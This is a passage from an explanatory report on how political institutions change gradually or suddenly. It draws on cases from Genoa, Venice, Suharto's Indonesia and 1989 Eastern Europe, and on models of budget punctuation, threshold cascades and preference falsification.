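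The comparison of Genoa before 1154 with Genoa after 1164 is the best evidence for the theory, because the outside conditions were similar and the outcome was different. The changes were inside the city, where there was more wealth to fight over, the clans were stronger and loyalty to them was arguably fiercer. The harbour example shows how the imperial threat could hide these changes. If T was 8 when the threat appeared, and the threat reduced the value of betrayal by 3 while trade raised it by 2, T would fall to 7 and the families would cooperate more securely than before. When the threat disappeared, T would jump to 10.

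In 1194 the next emperor needed Genoa's navy, so he promised rewards and threatened war to get the clans to accept a new arrangement. They hired an outsider, the *podestà*, for one year at a time as military leader, judge and administrator. He brought his own soldiers and judges. If one clan attacked, he would help the other fight back. The clans could believe this because he received his high salary at the end of his term, and a clan that had seized the city would have no reason to pay it. For the same reason, he had no interest in destroying either clan. A committee from the city's neighbourhoods, too large for any clan to dominate, chose his successor.

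The *podestà* restored peace and growth for a time, but his office depended on a balance of force, so every clan kept arming in case the balance failed. Families joined in *alberghi*, clan-like associations whose members took a common surname, and by the fifteenth century about thirty of these dominated Genoa's politics and economy. The clans had recruited the commoners as clients, and the commoners had also grown richer through overseas trade. They became a faction able to disrupt the nobles' arrangements, and the system eventually collapsed.

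Venetian clans had also fought for centuries over the office of Doge, the city's elected ruler. When Byzantine naval power declined in the late eleventh century, the gains from cooperation grew, and the Venetians developed rules that gave the clans less to fight about. Councils limited the Doge's power from 1032 onwards, and from 1172 he could not act against their advice. To choose a new Doge, the nobles of the Great Council drew a committee of thirty by lot, and nine more rounds of lots and delegation followed before a candidate went to the assembly for approval. No family could have more than one member on a committee, and nobody could vote on a relative. Other offices were numerous and short-term, so they rotated among many clans. All the important clans also shared in the profits of empire.

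A Venetian clan that attacked the city's government could expect all the others to unite against it, since each had a share to lose. It also had little reason to fortify its houses or maintain a private following, because neither would bring it more offices or money. The clans gradually became less important, which made the arrangement safer. The nobility also admitted rising families several times. Venice's hardest test came early, before these effects had accumulated, as the model predicts for a self-reinforcing institution.

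Greif and Laitin admit that they cannot say why the two cities adopted such different rules, although they suggest that Venice may have started with less inequality among its clans. The initial difference in clan strength could therefore explain both the rules and the outcome. They also acknowledge that building a model from the cases it explains risks being circular. They propose testing the model by checking whether marriages between clans became more common in Venice than in Genoa, as it implies they should have.

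Genoa also complicates the condition about visibility. The clans must have noticed the fortifications, since they had built them. They kept building because a clan that stopped alone would have been exposed. They saw the danger but could not agree to disarm, and the agreement of 1194 required pressure from an emperor. Visibility probably leads to deliberate reform only when the parties can also trust each other to carry it out.

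### Suharto's balancing act

President Suharto of Indonesia, whose regime was discussed earlier as a case of sudden collapse, seemed to gain control for most of his three decades in power. In *Explaining Institutional Change*, edited by Mahoney and Thelen, the political scientist Dan Slater traces how a collective military government, established in 1966, became one-man rule. At first Suharto governed as first among equals with a circle of generals. He needed the army, but he built up a rival to it by merging more than two hundred civilian associations into seven and turning their federation, Golkar, into the regime's electoral machine.

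Slater describes three ways Suharto then took decision-making power away from others. He packed important posts with loyalists. After riots in January 1974, for example, he replaced a powerful general with a man who had no political base of his own. He also rigged procedures, and by 1978 he could appoint and suspend Golkar's central board. Finally, he bypassed institutions he did not fully control. From 1978, state banks had to pay 8 per cent of their profits to his foundations, and by 1980 a team in his own secretariat handled government procurement.

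Suharto made sure that neither the army nor Golkar could rule without him by favouring each at different times. As a result, neither had a clearly privileged stake in keeping him. Slater adds that a dictatorship blocks the small corrections people could use to adapt it, so serious challenges tend to be sudden if they come at all. In May 1998, after a financial crash and deadly riots, Golkar's chairman publicly asked Suharto to resign, and fourteen ministers refused to join a new cabinet. Suharto resigned on 21 May.

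Suharto's own power to decide had not eroded before the crisis, but the army's share of decisions had shrunk, and fewer organisations had a reason to defend the regime. The number of such organisations behaves much like a quasi-parameter. But in *A theory of gradual institutional change*, Mahoney and Thelen argue that the regime was not self-enforcing and lasted because Suharto kept building and rebuilding coalitions. Their reading fits the details of Slater's account better than a model in which people simply repeat their best response. The case also cannot show how much the internal weakness mattered, because the shock of 1998, when the economy shrank by about 13 per cent, was far greater than the unrest the regime had survived in 1974 and 1978.

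### An inheritance tax on power

Clair Yang's *A theory of political divergence and gradual institutional change* (2026) presents a formal theory centred on the choice of allies. Yang divides society into groups such as rulers, elites and commoners. In the short run, the groups form coalitions, which determine the type of regime and who receives what. In the long run, this distribution changes each group's wealth and power, and therefore which coalitions can form later. A ruler may ally with powerful nobles or, in what Yang calls a "weak-coalition autocracy", with weaker groups against the nobles.

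Some of these arrangements stabilise society and reproduce themselves over generations. Yang calls them self-enforcing, although Greif and Laitin's term "self-reinforcing" would be closer. Others are self-undermining because they gradually strengthen groups that may later challenge the regime.

Yang compares certain institutions to an inheritance tax on political power. Where the eldest son inherits, a duke's son becomes a duke. In some medieval Muslim states, by contrast, the son of a general from the Mamluk military elite generally could not join his father's ranks. A Chinese minister's son might spend decades preparing for a competitive examination. Rules like the Mamluk and Chinese ones let a ruler recruit from outside the established families and stop those families from accumulating power.

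The rate of this "tax" can determine whether a family's power grows or shrinks over time. In a hypothetical example, a family starts with 10 units of power and increases what it has by half in each generation. If it can pass on 75 per cent, its power grows by 12.5 per cent per generation and reaches about 32 units after ten generations. If it can pass on only 60 per cent, its power shrinks by 10 per cent per generation and falls to about 3.5 units. In either case, a single generation might not notice much change. If a shock strengthens the family for a few years, the extra power will compound in the first case and fade in the second. This fits Yang's claim that some societies gradually absorb a shock while in others it starts a chain reaction.

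The historical cases, from medieval Europe, imperial China and the medieval Muslim world, illustrate the theory but do not test it against rival explanations. *A Theory of Power Structure and Institutional Compatibility*, by Roland, Jia and Xie, offers one such rival, attributing the contrast between China and Europe to the underlying structure of power. In this account, European rulers had weaker absolute power, and institutions such as the civil service examination reflect such differences. If this is right, the examination may be more a result of weak elites than a cause. Indonesia also suggests that elites who are too weak to threaten a ruler may be unable to save him, or have too little reason to try.

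### Can anyone identify a quasi-parameter in advance?

Mahoney and Thelen object in *A theory of gradual institutional change* that Greif and Laitin give no clear way to tell quasi-parameters from ordinary parameters beforehand, or to identify which ones an institution is likely to affect. This is a serious objection, because after a collapse a historian can nearly always find something that had been changing and call it the quasi-parameter. Greif and Laitin themselves write that the distinction is not rigid and rests on observation, and they leave for later work which features make an institution reinforce or undermine itself.

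However, a model of why people obey narrows the search. The harbour agreement depends on only a few quantities, and an analyst can check whether cooperation changes each one. A theory of dictatorship by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which Greif and Laitin discuss, is a more realistic example. In it, a dictator's supporters stay loyal if they are few compared with everyone who has a role in choosing a leader, because a successor could easily replace them. But people who are left out have a reason to emigrate. If 100 supporters come from a pool of 10,000 and half the pool leaves, the ratio doubles from 1 to 2 per cent and loyalty weakens. Since loyalty depends on this ratio in the theory, an analyst could start measuring it before any regime fell.

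Greif and Laitin also predicted that Nigeria's ethnic divisions would remain politically dominant, because the government shared out oil money among states and groups could claim a state by stressing their distinctness. The number of states grew from twelve in the late 1960s to thirty-six by 1996. In Estonia, they expected the division between Estonians and Russian-speakers to weaken as young Russian-speakers learned Estonian and assimilated. That division still mattered in 2025, when Estonia's parliament voted to stop resident Russian and Belarusian citizens from voting in local elections. This doesn't refute the forecast, which is hard to refute because it had no date.

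The objection therefore most weakens the theory's ability to predict when a break will come. An analyst in Genoa in 1160 could have recorded the growth of trade, counted the fortified houses, and concluded that the peace was becoming more fragile. To predict when it would fail, the analyst would also have needed to know how much the clans valued the future and when the emperor would leave Italy.

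## Friction and delayed correction

From 1997 to 2007 the US federal minimum wage stayed at $5.15 an hour while prices rose. Congress then raised it in three yearly steps to $7.25, an increase of 41 per cent. This report earlier used the wage as an example of drift, but over a longer period its history has been neglect followed by large corrections. Political scientists call this pattern punctuated equilibrium and have tested for it in thousands of government budget changes.

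### From fossils to public policy

The palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould introduced the term "punctuated equilibrium" in 1972. Most of their colleagues expected fossils to show species changing gradually, and blamed gaps in the record when the fossils didn't. Eldredge and Gould proposed that the record was largely accurate. In their account, a species barely changes for millions of years, and a new one forms when a small population at the edge of its range becomes isolated and diverges. This may take thousands of years, but it looks sudden in layers of rock.

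Stephen Krasner brought the idea to the study of the state in a 1984 review essay. He argued that crises make it possible to rebuild institutions, and that the new structures then persist after the conditions that produced them are gone. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones applied the idea to policy on single issues, such as nuclear power and pesticides. Policy on these issues changed little in most years, but when a new view of an issue gained support, the government changed course. In 2005 they extended this into a general theory of how governments process information.

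The explanation for sudden change shifted as the idea moved from biology to political science. In Eldredge and Gould's theory, a new species branches off from a stable one, which may live on alongside it. Pressure for change does not build up in the stable species. In Krasner's version, a crisis forces the institution itself to change. For Baumgartner and Jones, the quiet period is part of the cause, because problems grow while a government ignores them. A longer delay should therefore lead to a larger correction. Little of the biology remains in this version, and Jones and Baumgartner have since compared the process to an earthquake, in which friction holds two plates in place until the strain overcomes it.

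### How steady pressure produces jumps

Friction, in politics, means the obstacles, such as limited attention and vetoes, that delay an institution's response to changed conditions. A government can attend to only a few problems at once. On everything else, officials repeat what they did last year. Even when they want to change a policy, they may need the agreement of people who can block it. So the policy stays as it is until the problem is serious enough to get attention and overcome the opposition. The government then has to make up for years of missed adjustments, and in its hurry it may overcorrect.

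Suppose that conditions move one unit a year in the same direction, and that an institution fully catches up as soon as the gap between them exceeds a threshold. It acts when the gap reaches 2 if the threshold is 1, and when the gap reaches 6 if the threshold is 5.

| Over sixty years | Threshold of 1 | Threshold of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of corrections | 30 | 10 |
| Size of each correction | 2 | 6 |
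| Years with no change | 30 | 50 |
| Average gap at the end of a year | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Both institutions move sixty units in sixty years, so comparing only the first and last years would show no difference between them. The one with the higher threshold makes a third as many corrections, each three times as large, and is on average five times as far out of date. It also looks more stable, because it makes no corrections in five years out of six.

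Real conditions change at uneven speeds and sometimes reverse, so real corrections vary more in size and timing than those in the example. An analyst who knew the threshold and could measure the gap would still have a fair idea of when to expect the next correction, but the threshold is usually hard to know. It is easy to calculate how far the minimum wage has fallen behind prices, for example, yet Congress raised it after ten years at $5.15 and had still not raised it after sixteen years at $7.25.

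### Measuring jumps in budgets

Budgets suit this research because governments set numerical spending levels for dozens of purposes every year. Researchers calculate the yearly percentage change in each spending category, pool the results and look at the shape of the distribution. If governments adjusted spending in response to many small, independent influences, the changes would roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Friction should instead produce a tall peak of tiny changes and "fat tails", meaning more very large changes than in a bell curve.

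Kurtosis is the usual statistic for this. It takes each value's distance from the mean in standard deviations, raises it to the fourth power and averages the results. A normal distribution scores 3. Because of the fourth power, one extreme value can dominate the score, so most researchers now prefer L-kurtosis, which relies on the order of the values. The calculation considers four budget changes drawn at random and sorted, and subtracts three times the gap between the middle two from the gap between the largest and the smallest. L-kurtosis is the average of this figure over all such draws, scaled by the overall spread of the values. Evenly spread values score 0, a normal distribution scores about 0.12, and the upper limit is 1. In the example above, the yearly changes score −0.25, the lowest possible, with a threshold of 1, and 0.31 with a threshold of 5.

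The broadest test, *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009), compared budgets in European and North American democracies and found the peak and the fat tails in all of them, both presidential and parliamentary. Increases were more punctuated than cuts in most countries, and local budgets were less punctuated than national ones. Later work that draws on this and related studies puts national L-kurtosis between 0.37 for the United Kingdom, where a majority government can usually pass what it wants, and 0.54 for the United States, where power is divided. The friction explanation predicts this order, although the two countries differ in many other ways.

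A comparison within countries avoids that problem. Baumgartner et al. (2009) studied Belgium, Denmark and the United States and found that kurtosis rises as decisions become harder to make. Asking a question in parliament takes a politician little effort, passing a law takes a majority, and a budget has to settle many competing claims at once. The voters and the problems are the same at each stage, so differences between countries cannot explain the pattern. But some of the rise may come from comparing different kinds of data, such as money and parliamentary questions.

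### When a government doesn't know

A government can act late because of friction or because it has not heard about a problem. Dictators therefore do not necessarily make smoother policy than democracies, even though fewer people can block them. Suppose a ruler faces no vetoes and would act whenever the gap exceeded 1, but his officials report only a fifth of the true gap. He will act only when the true gap exceeds 5, just like the institution with the higher threshold.

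Chan and Zhao (2016), in *Punctuated Equilibrium and the Information Disadvantage of Authoritarianism*, argue that this describes China. Lower officials advance by meeting the Communist Party's targets, so they have reason to report that current policy works. Leaders can order investigations of problems they already know about, but these seldom uncover others. Citizens can complain through a petition system that handles more than ten million cases a year, but officials often make complaining difficult or risky. In a democracy, opposition groups block many changes, but they also keep attacking existing policy, which exposes problems.

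To test this, Chan and Zhao collected spending figures for 28 Chinese provinces and autonomous regions from 1995 to 2012 and calculated the yearly change in each category's share of the budget. The average L-kurtosis was 0.87, compared with 0.40 for American states and 0.36 for Danish local governments. They then ranked the regions by labour disputes per person, on the theory that officials who see unrest coming adjust policy sooner. Regions with more disputes tended to have less punctuated budgets. The rank correlation was −0.276, which means that in about 64 per cent of pairs of regions, the one with more disputes had the lower L-kurtosis.

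That correlation is weak, and other factors could explain it. Guangdong, a rich and open province, had one of the least punctuated budgets, perhaps because of its wealth or better accounting. China also reorganised its budget categories in 2007, so the results depend on how well the old categories match the new ones. Chan and Zhao checked whether very small budget items had inflated their scores. After they removed these items step by step, Chinese budgets were still more punctuated than those of any democracy in their comparison.

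Baumgartner, Carammia and colleagues (2017), in *Budgetary Change in Authoritarian and Democratic Regimes*, used a cleaner design, comparing Russia, Turkey, Brazil and Malta each with itself under different regimes. They reasoned that autocrats' budgets should be smoother if autocrats benefit from having fewer vetoes, but should jump more if they suffer more from poor information. For the first three countries they sorted the years by the ratings of Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties. For Malta they compared British rule, colonial self-government and independence. The Hong Kong figures in the table come from an earlier study by Lam and Chan.

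| Place | Less free period | L-kurtosis | Freer period | L-kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 2004–06, 2010–14 | 0.515 | 1998–2003 | 0.446 |
| Turkey | 1970–72, 1979–2004 | 0.706 | 1973–78 | 0.657 |
| Brazil | 1972–85, 1995–2001 | 0.354 | 2002–10 | 0.321 |
| Malta | British rule, to 1921 | 0.652 | 2001–11 | 0.499 |
| Hong Kong | 1946–85 | 0.713 | 1985–2007 | 0.490 |

In every row the freer period has the lower score, and Malta's years of self-government fall in between, at 0.569. The theory came partly from the Hong Kong case, so that case should not count as a test of it. If regime type made no difference, the chance that the other four would all match the prediction is about one in sixteen.

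The differences are small, however. The largest within Russia, Turkey or Brazil is 0.07, while Turkey in its free years scored 0.34 higher than Brazil in its free years. Russia when "Not Free" also scored slightly below the United States. Most of what makes one country's budget change more abruptly than another's is therefore something other than political freedom. Even the direction of Brazil's difference is doubtful, because its L-kurtosis fell in the freer period while its ordinary kurtosis rose from 87 to 231. Autocracies also publish incomplete budgets. Baumgartner and colleagues suspect that if rulers hide anything, they hide large, unpopular changes, in which case the true scores for the less free periods would be higher.

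*Punctuated equilibrium in democracy and autocracy* (Sebők and Berki, 2018) used 2,580 observations of Hungarian spending between 1868 and 2013. It found that budgets were less punctuated under democracy, as the information theory predicts, but most punctuated in "partly free" periods, which the theory does not predict. *Punctuated equilibrium and progressive friction in socialist autocracy, democracy and hybrid regimes* (Sebők, Balázs and Molnár, 2022) then compared Hungary's communist period, the democracy of 1990 to 2010 and the first eight years of Viktor Orbán's rule from 2010. It measured how the attention given to each subject shifted from one legislature to the next in questions to ministers, laws, planned budgets and actual spending.

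Hungary's parliamentary questions, laws and planned budgets were more punctuated under communism than under democracy. Actual spending was less punctuated under communism, which is a problem for the theory because spending is the closest of the four to what a government does. Under Orbán, budgets were the most punctuated of all, but the budget data covered only three of his years, and questions and laws were less punctuated than under communism. Together with the other comparisons, these results make it likely that poor information adds to friction, but they do not support a rule that autocracies always make larger jumps than democracies.

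### Other sources of fat tails

A distribution of changes can have fat tails without friction. In a hypothetical budget, nine out of ten yearly changes come from stable categories, such as museum upkeep, and one in ten comes from volatile ones, such as disaster relief. In each group the changes follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 2 per cent in the stable categories and 20 per cent in the volatile ones. Nobody ignores information or waits for a threshold before acting, yet the pooled changes have an L-kurtosis of about 0.48, which is inside the range for real national budgets.

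The events that governments respond to can also have fat tails. A government that responded at once to every war and banking crisis would still have sudden jumps in its budget, because wars and banking crises are sudden. Small budget lines can produce large percentage changes too, since a programme that grows from one million to three million counts as a rise of 200 per cent. Baumgartner and colleagues found the scores for democratic Malta so sensitive to this that they left out spending below one million euros.

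The 2009 study also fitted budget changes to a power law, a formula in which the frequency of changes falls by a constant factor each time their size doubles. Power laws form a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, but over a limited range other distributions can look almost as straight. In a 2020 article with Matthias Fatke, summarised in *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead*, two of the study's co-authors, Breunig and Jones, cautioned against identifying power laws from such graphs. The fat tails are well established, but the exact formula is less certain.

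Workman and Thomas (2024) report a growing debate about whether L-kurtosis captures what the theory means by punctuation. One reason for doubt is that the statistic ignores the order of events. Randomly shuffling sixty years of budget changes would leave the L-kurtosis the same, although the theory describes a sequence in which correction follows neglect. A direct test would measure the gap between policy and conditions each year and check whether large changes follow large gaps and close them. This is possible for a minimum wage or a pension, where the gap is a number, but much harder for defence or education, where people disagree about how much spending is needed under given conditions.

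### Large corrections and lost control

Even a perfect test of this kind would concern changes in policy. For almost three years China tried to suppress every outbreak of Covid-19 with lockdowns and mass testing. Protests broke out in several cities in November 2022, and on 7 December the government dropped most of the controls. This change was very abrupt, and it fits Chan and Zhao's description of leaders who act late and then drastically. But the same party and leader remained in charge, so it was not a rupture in the sense used here. If anything, the leaders showed that they had effective control by reversing such a large policy within days.

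Hungary went through a rupture in 1989 and 1990, when the communist party gave up its monopoly of power, lost a free election and left office. The budget studies are not designed to detect this. Baumgartner and colleagues use changes of regime to divide their data into periods, so they compare jumps under one regime with jumps under another. Sebők and colleagues removed sixteen extreme values from their data because these would have skewed the results. The removed values included the changes in spending on the environment, energy and foreign trade between the last communist legislature and the first democratic one. Removing them is reasonable in a study of ordinary policy, but it leaves out some of the largest changes that came with the rupture.

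A budget can also change little during a rupture. Officers who seize power will normally keep paying teachers, and the next year's budget may look much like the current one. Some events, such as the Parliament Act of 1911, are both a correction and a rupture. Classifying such an event requires comparing who could make and reverse which decisions before and after it.

To cover breaks, the friction model must also include how large a gap people will tolerate before they stop obeying. The institution with a threshold of 5 corrects itself whenever the gap reaches 6. Suppose people abandon it if the gap reaches a limit that starts at 9 and falls by 2 every twelve years, perhaps because the institution's own effects wear down its support, as with a quasi-parameter. The institution corrects itself by the same amount in years 6, 12, 18 and 24. From year 25 the limit is 5, so people leave when the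 gap reaches 5 in year 29, one year before the fifth correction was due.

The first four corrections would not have warned an observer, because neither their size nor their timing had changed. An institution with a threshold of 1 would have survived, since its gap never exceeds 2. Large, late corrections are therefore a reason for concern even when all of them have worked. The concern is greater where rulers wait for signs of unrest before they act, as Chan and Zhao believe Chinese officials do. If rulers act only when people are close to giving up on them, even a small misjudgment of how close could make them act too late.

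## Tipping points and sudden coordination

In the friction example, everyone gave up on the institution at the same moment. In practice people differ, and many will defy a rule only after enough others have done so, because a lone offender is easy to punish. So a slow change in what people want can cause their behavior to change suddenly.

### A crowd of a hundred

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

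If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, one person still breaks the window, but nobody joins in. Even though the two crowds differ by a single person, anyone reading about the two events would assume that the first crowd was full of radicals and the second was peaceful.

Suppose that in the second crowd, food prices rise gradually until one of the two people with threshold 2 is angry enough to follow a single rioter. The average threshold falls by only 0.01, and the other 99 people are no angrier than before, but the number of rioters goes from 1 to 100.

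For any crowd, let F(p) be the share of people whose threshold is p or lower. If a share p is rioting now, the share rioting in the next round is F(p), and the riot stops growing when F(p) = p. Granovetter applied this rule to thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When thresholds are similar, hardly anyone has one near zero and the riot stays small. As their spread widens, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about 6, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. The average stays at 25, so a survey that reported only the average threshold would miss this change.

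Chance also affects whether a crowd riots. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city where thresholds are evenly spread from 0 to 99 per cent, 37 per cent of them will contain nobody willing to start. Another 14 per cent will have one person who starts and nobody willing to join a lone rioter. About half of all crowds will therefore have at most one rioter, while others from the same city may riot on a large scale.

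This sensitivity partly depends on the assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) used Granovetter's bell curve of thresholds at its critical spread, but let simulated people act a little early or late by mistake, with an average error rate of 3 per cent. With exact thresholds, only a quarter of the riots spread to nearly everyone. With small errors, every riot in groups of 100 spread that far within 25 rounds, because sooner or later somebody joined early and kept it going. Groups of 1,000 needed only ten rounds, while groups of ten remained unpredictable.

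One person's absence is therefore unlikely to save a government that millions are ready to defy. But errors may also set off a riot that exact thresholds would have ruled out, because someone may start by mistake in a group where nobody should be willing to. These results come from computer simulations in which everyone sees everyone else's behaviour, which real people don't.

### Opinions people keep to themselves

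Thresholds are hard to observe, and people living under a dictatorship have good reasons to conceal theirs. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran based a theory of revolution on preference falsification, his term for publicly supporting something other than what one privately wants. People who do this lose some self-respect, but opposing a strong government can do them far more harm.

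Suppose a clerk dislikes the government, and pretending to support it does her 3 units of harm. Joining the opposition alone would do her 8 units of harm, and this falls by 0.2 for each per cent of the population that joins. The two harms are equal when 25 per cent have joined, so that is her threshold. Over the years she comes to dislike the government more, until pretending does her 5 units of harm and her threshold is 15 per cent. Then the government relaxes its policing, which lowers the harm of opposing it alone from 8 to 6, and her threshold drops to 5 per cent. As long as nobody else protests, she behaves the same way at all three stages.

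In Greif and Laitin's account, people may keep obeying because they haven't noticed that obeying is no longer in their interest. The clerk, by contrast, has noticed everything she can, and she is right to obey as long as others do.

Kuran proposed a measure of how ready a society is for revolution. It is the share of support that the opposition could gain minus the jump in its expected support needed to set off the change. In two of his examples, public opposition is zero. In the first, people would have to expect the opposition to have 50 per cent support, after which it would grow to 80 per cent, so the score is 0.3. In the second, an expectation of 20 per cent would be enough for it to grow to 100 per cent, so the score is 0.8.

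Iran is his most detailed case. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, a CIA study described the country as stable. In the spring of 1978 even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the opposition from exile, told close associates that the Shah would survive the protests. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

Kuran does not think that growing misery is enough to cause a revolution. He cites research by David Snyder and Charles Tilly, who found that collective violence in France between 1830 and 1960 did not rise and fall with hardship. He argues that looser repression helped start both the French Revolution of 1789 and the Iranian Revolution. The Shah had given the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians in military courts. These measures were popular, but they also made it safer for people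 to discover how many others shared their views.

### Eastern Europe in 1989

Kuran's article appeared in the spring of 1989. In Hungary, large marches were pushing a reformist government into negotiations, and that summer the opposition party Solidarity won Poland's partly free elections. The Nation's *History Didn’t Bring Down the Berlin Wall—Activists Did* describes how East German demonstrators drew energy from this wider revolt. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and the security forces held back. Larger crowds came on the following Mondays. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November, and by the end of the month one-party rule in Czechoslovakia was over.

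A couple of days before the Berlin Wall opened, the journalist Mark Baker was in Prague asking people whether political change might come to their country too. They all said it never could. He wrote an article dismissing the idea, and the Czechoslovak revolution began within two weeks.

Kuran explained the events of that year in *Now out of Never* (1991). East Europeans had hidden their dislike of communist rule, which misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. The people Baker spoke to need not have been lying. Each knew only their own private opinion for certain, and everyone else's public behaviour suggested the government was safe.

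A simpler explanation is that people were all responding to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who had made it clear that he would not send troops to save these governments. Granovetter discusses a similar case from the sociologist Max Weber, in which everyone in the street opens an umbrella when it starts to rain. A threshold model is of little use there because people are reacting to the rain and hardly at all to each other.

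Soviet policy surely mattered, and it would have made opposition less risky for the clerk. But if it had been the only cause, the crowds in Leipzig should have been large from the beginning. Instead they grew from week to week, as they would if each peaceful march made the next one look safer. This timing favours Kuran's account but doesn't prove it, because some of the latecomers may have taken longer to believe that the tanks would stay in their barracks.

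### Can anyone test a theory of surprises?

In *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995), Kuran argued that revolutions will keep surprising people. His theory also explains why revolutions look obvious afterwards. Once a government has fallen, people can safely talk about their old grievances, and they benefit from claiming that they turned against it early. Historians then find plenty of evidence of discontent that nobody could have collected beforehand.

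Kuran's theory seems impossible to test. If a government collapses, he can say that people were hiding their opposition, and if it survives, he can say that too few were doing so or that nothing prompted them to act.

Researchers can, however, look for hidden opinions before a collapse. In a list experiment, they show one group of people the names of several politicians and ask only how many they support. A second group sees the same list with the president's name added. If the first group supports 1.1 politicians on average and the second 1.9, about 80 per cent must support the president, and no individual has revealed an opinion. Frye and colleagues (2017) used this method in Russia in early 2015 for *Is Putin's popularity real?* and estimated Vladimir Putin's support at about 80 per cent, within ten points of ordinary polls. Observers who had attributed his ratings to fear were mostly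 wrong, at least for that year.

The theory also implies that people with the strongest private objections and the least to lose will change sides first, and sincere supporters last. Researchers can check this against arrest records or letters written at the time, which are better evidence than memories.

Predicting the date is much harder. A survey might find that a third of the population secretly opposed the government, but it could not measure thresholds precisely enough to predict whether next month's march would spread. The sociologist François Chazel gives some credit to the view that revolutions are unpredictable because it is too uncertain whether discontented people will mobilise.

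The claim that nobody sees revolutions coming is too strong. Slantchev and Matush (2019) reject it for 1989, even without counting those who thought communism was doomed but gave no timetable. In early 1988, American intelligence analysts saw a moderate chance of popular upheaval in Poland, Romania and Hungary. They were right about the pressure on these regimes, but they wrongly expected Gorbachev to intervene if party rule was at stake. In the 1980s, the sociologist Randall Collins forecast the decline of the Soviet empire from its overstretched military position, but he expected it to take decades.

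Kuran's theory makes testable claims about who hides their views and who changes sides first. His claim about surprise is harder to test, because one good forecast would not refute it and another surprise would add little support.

### A jump that does not reverse

The jump in Granovetter's bell-curve example belongs to a type that mathematicians call a fold. The simplest equation that produces one is

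dx/dt = r + ax − x³.

Let x describe how people behave towards an institution, positive when most obey it and negative when most defy it. The left-hand side is the rate at which x changes. The parameter r represents conditions, such as wages or the risk of arrest, that encourage obedience or defiance regardless of what other people do. The parameter a measures how strongly each actor's behaviour reinforces that of others. The last term keeps x from growing without limit.

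Behaviour settles where the right-hand side is zero. With a = 1 and r = 0, it can settle at x = 1, where most people obey, or at x = −1, where most defy. It also balances at 0, but the slightest push moves it away. Suppose it starts at 1 and r slowly falls as conditions get worse. The upper resting point moves down until it disappears where a − 3x² = 0, which gives x = √(a/3), or about 0.58. Substituting this into the equation gives r ≈ −0.385. If r falls any further, the only resting point left is near −1.15, and x drops to it.

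| Conditions (r) | a = 1, while r falls | a = 1, while r rises again | a = −1, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.20 | 1.09 | −0.88 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| −0.20 | 0.88 | −1.09 | −0.19 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | −1.15 | −0.34 |
| −0.40 | −1.16 | −1.16 | −0.36 |

When r returns to its old value of 0, x stays at −1. Obedience comes back only after r rises above 0.385. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. People may go on defying a government that restores the wages it cut, because they now take their cue from a defiant crowd. The Shah abolished a ministry for women and jailed some of his former ministers to satisfy the opposition, but the protests continued. Kuran doubts that people would have believed even a complete change of policy at that point.

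When a is zero or negative, there is no jump, however far r falls. People respond to conditions but hardly to each other, so behaviour changes smoothly and recovers when conditions do.

Increasing a delays the break and makes it bigger. If a rises from 1 to 2, the upper resting point lasts until r reaches −1.09, nearly three times as far as before, and x then falls by 2.45 instead of 1.73. People who obey mainly because everyone else does can therefore keep an institution going through a lot of hardship and then abandon it almost completely.

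The equation is only an analogy until someone can estimate *a* for an actual institution. Researchers could start by asking people whether they would join a strike if a tenth of their colleagues did, and then if half did.

### When the authorities give way

Disobedience can also spread through a population without ending in a confrontation. DellaPosta, Nee and Opper (2017), in *Endogenous dynamics of institutional change*, attribute this to what people gain by departing from the official rules, how much more they gain when their neighbours do the same, and whether officials accommodate them. If enough people depart from the rules, politicians may tolerate the new practice and eventually legalise it.

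A hypothetical workshop shows how the three work together. Going private would earn it an extra 3, but the expected penalty is 5. Each private neighbour adds 1 to that gain, perhaps by selling it parts or lending it money, so the workshop switches once it has two private neighbours. After many workshops have switched, local officials find that they depend on the workshops' taxes and cut the penalty to 2. Now even a workshop with no private neighbours will switch.

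DellaPosta and colleagues illustrate the theory with private manufacturing in the Yangzi delta region of China after 1978 and gay bars in San Francisco in the 1960s and 1970s. In China, larger private firms had no legal status at first, and many registered as collectives. The government amended the constitution to permit private firms of this size in 1988 and to protect private property in 2004. California repealed its law against gay sex in 1975, when the bars were already well established.

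They also tested the theory in an agent-based simulation, a computer model in which many separate actors each follow simple rules. Such a simulation can show that the three factors are enough to produce a cascade, but not that they explain what happened in China or California. Because both of those cases are successes, a stronger test would compare them with places where officials cracked down and the practice died out.

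Two decisions by the Chinese government suggest one limit to accommodation. In 1988 it legalised private firms, and in June 1989 it sent the army against demonstrators in Beijing who were demanding political change. The firms had broken economic rules, but they brought in revenue and did not dispute the party's right to rule, whereas the demonstrators directly challenged its formal control.

This also affects whether to call the Chinese case a transfer without rupture. Private owners now make many decisions that state planners used to make. But in November 2020 the authorities stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, one of the country's largest financial companies, two days before trading was due to start. The party can still reverse any single firm's decisions. Because private firms provide most urban jobs, it would find it much harder to do without them all. It has therefore probably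 lost effective control over whether China has a private economy, though it still controls individual firms.

### Looking for warning signs

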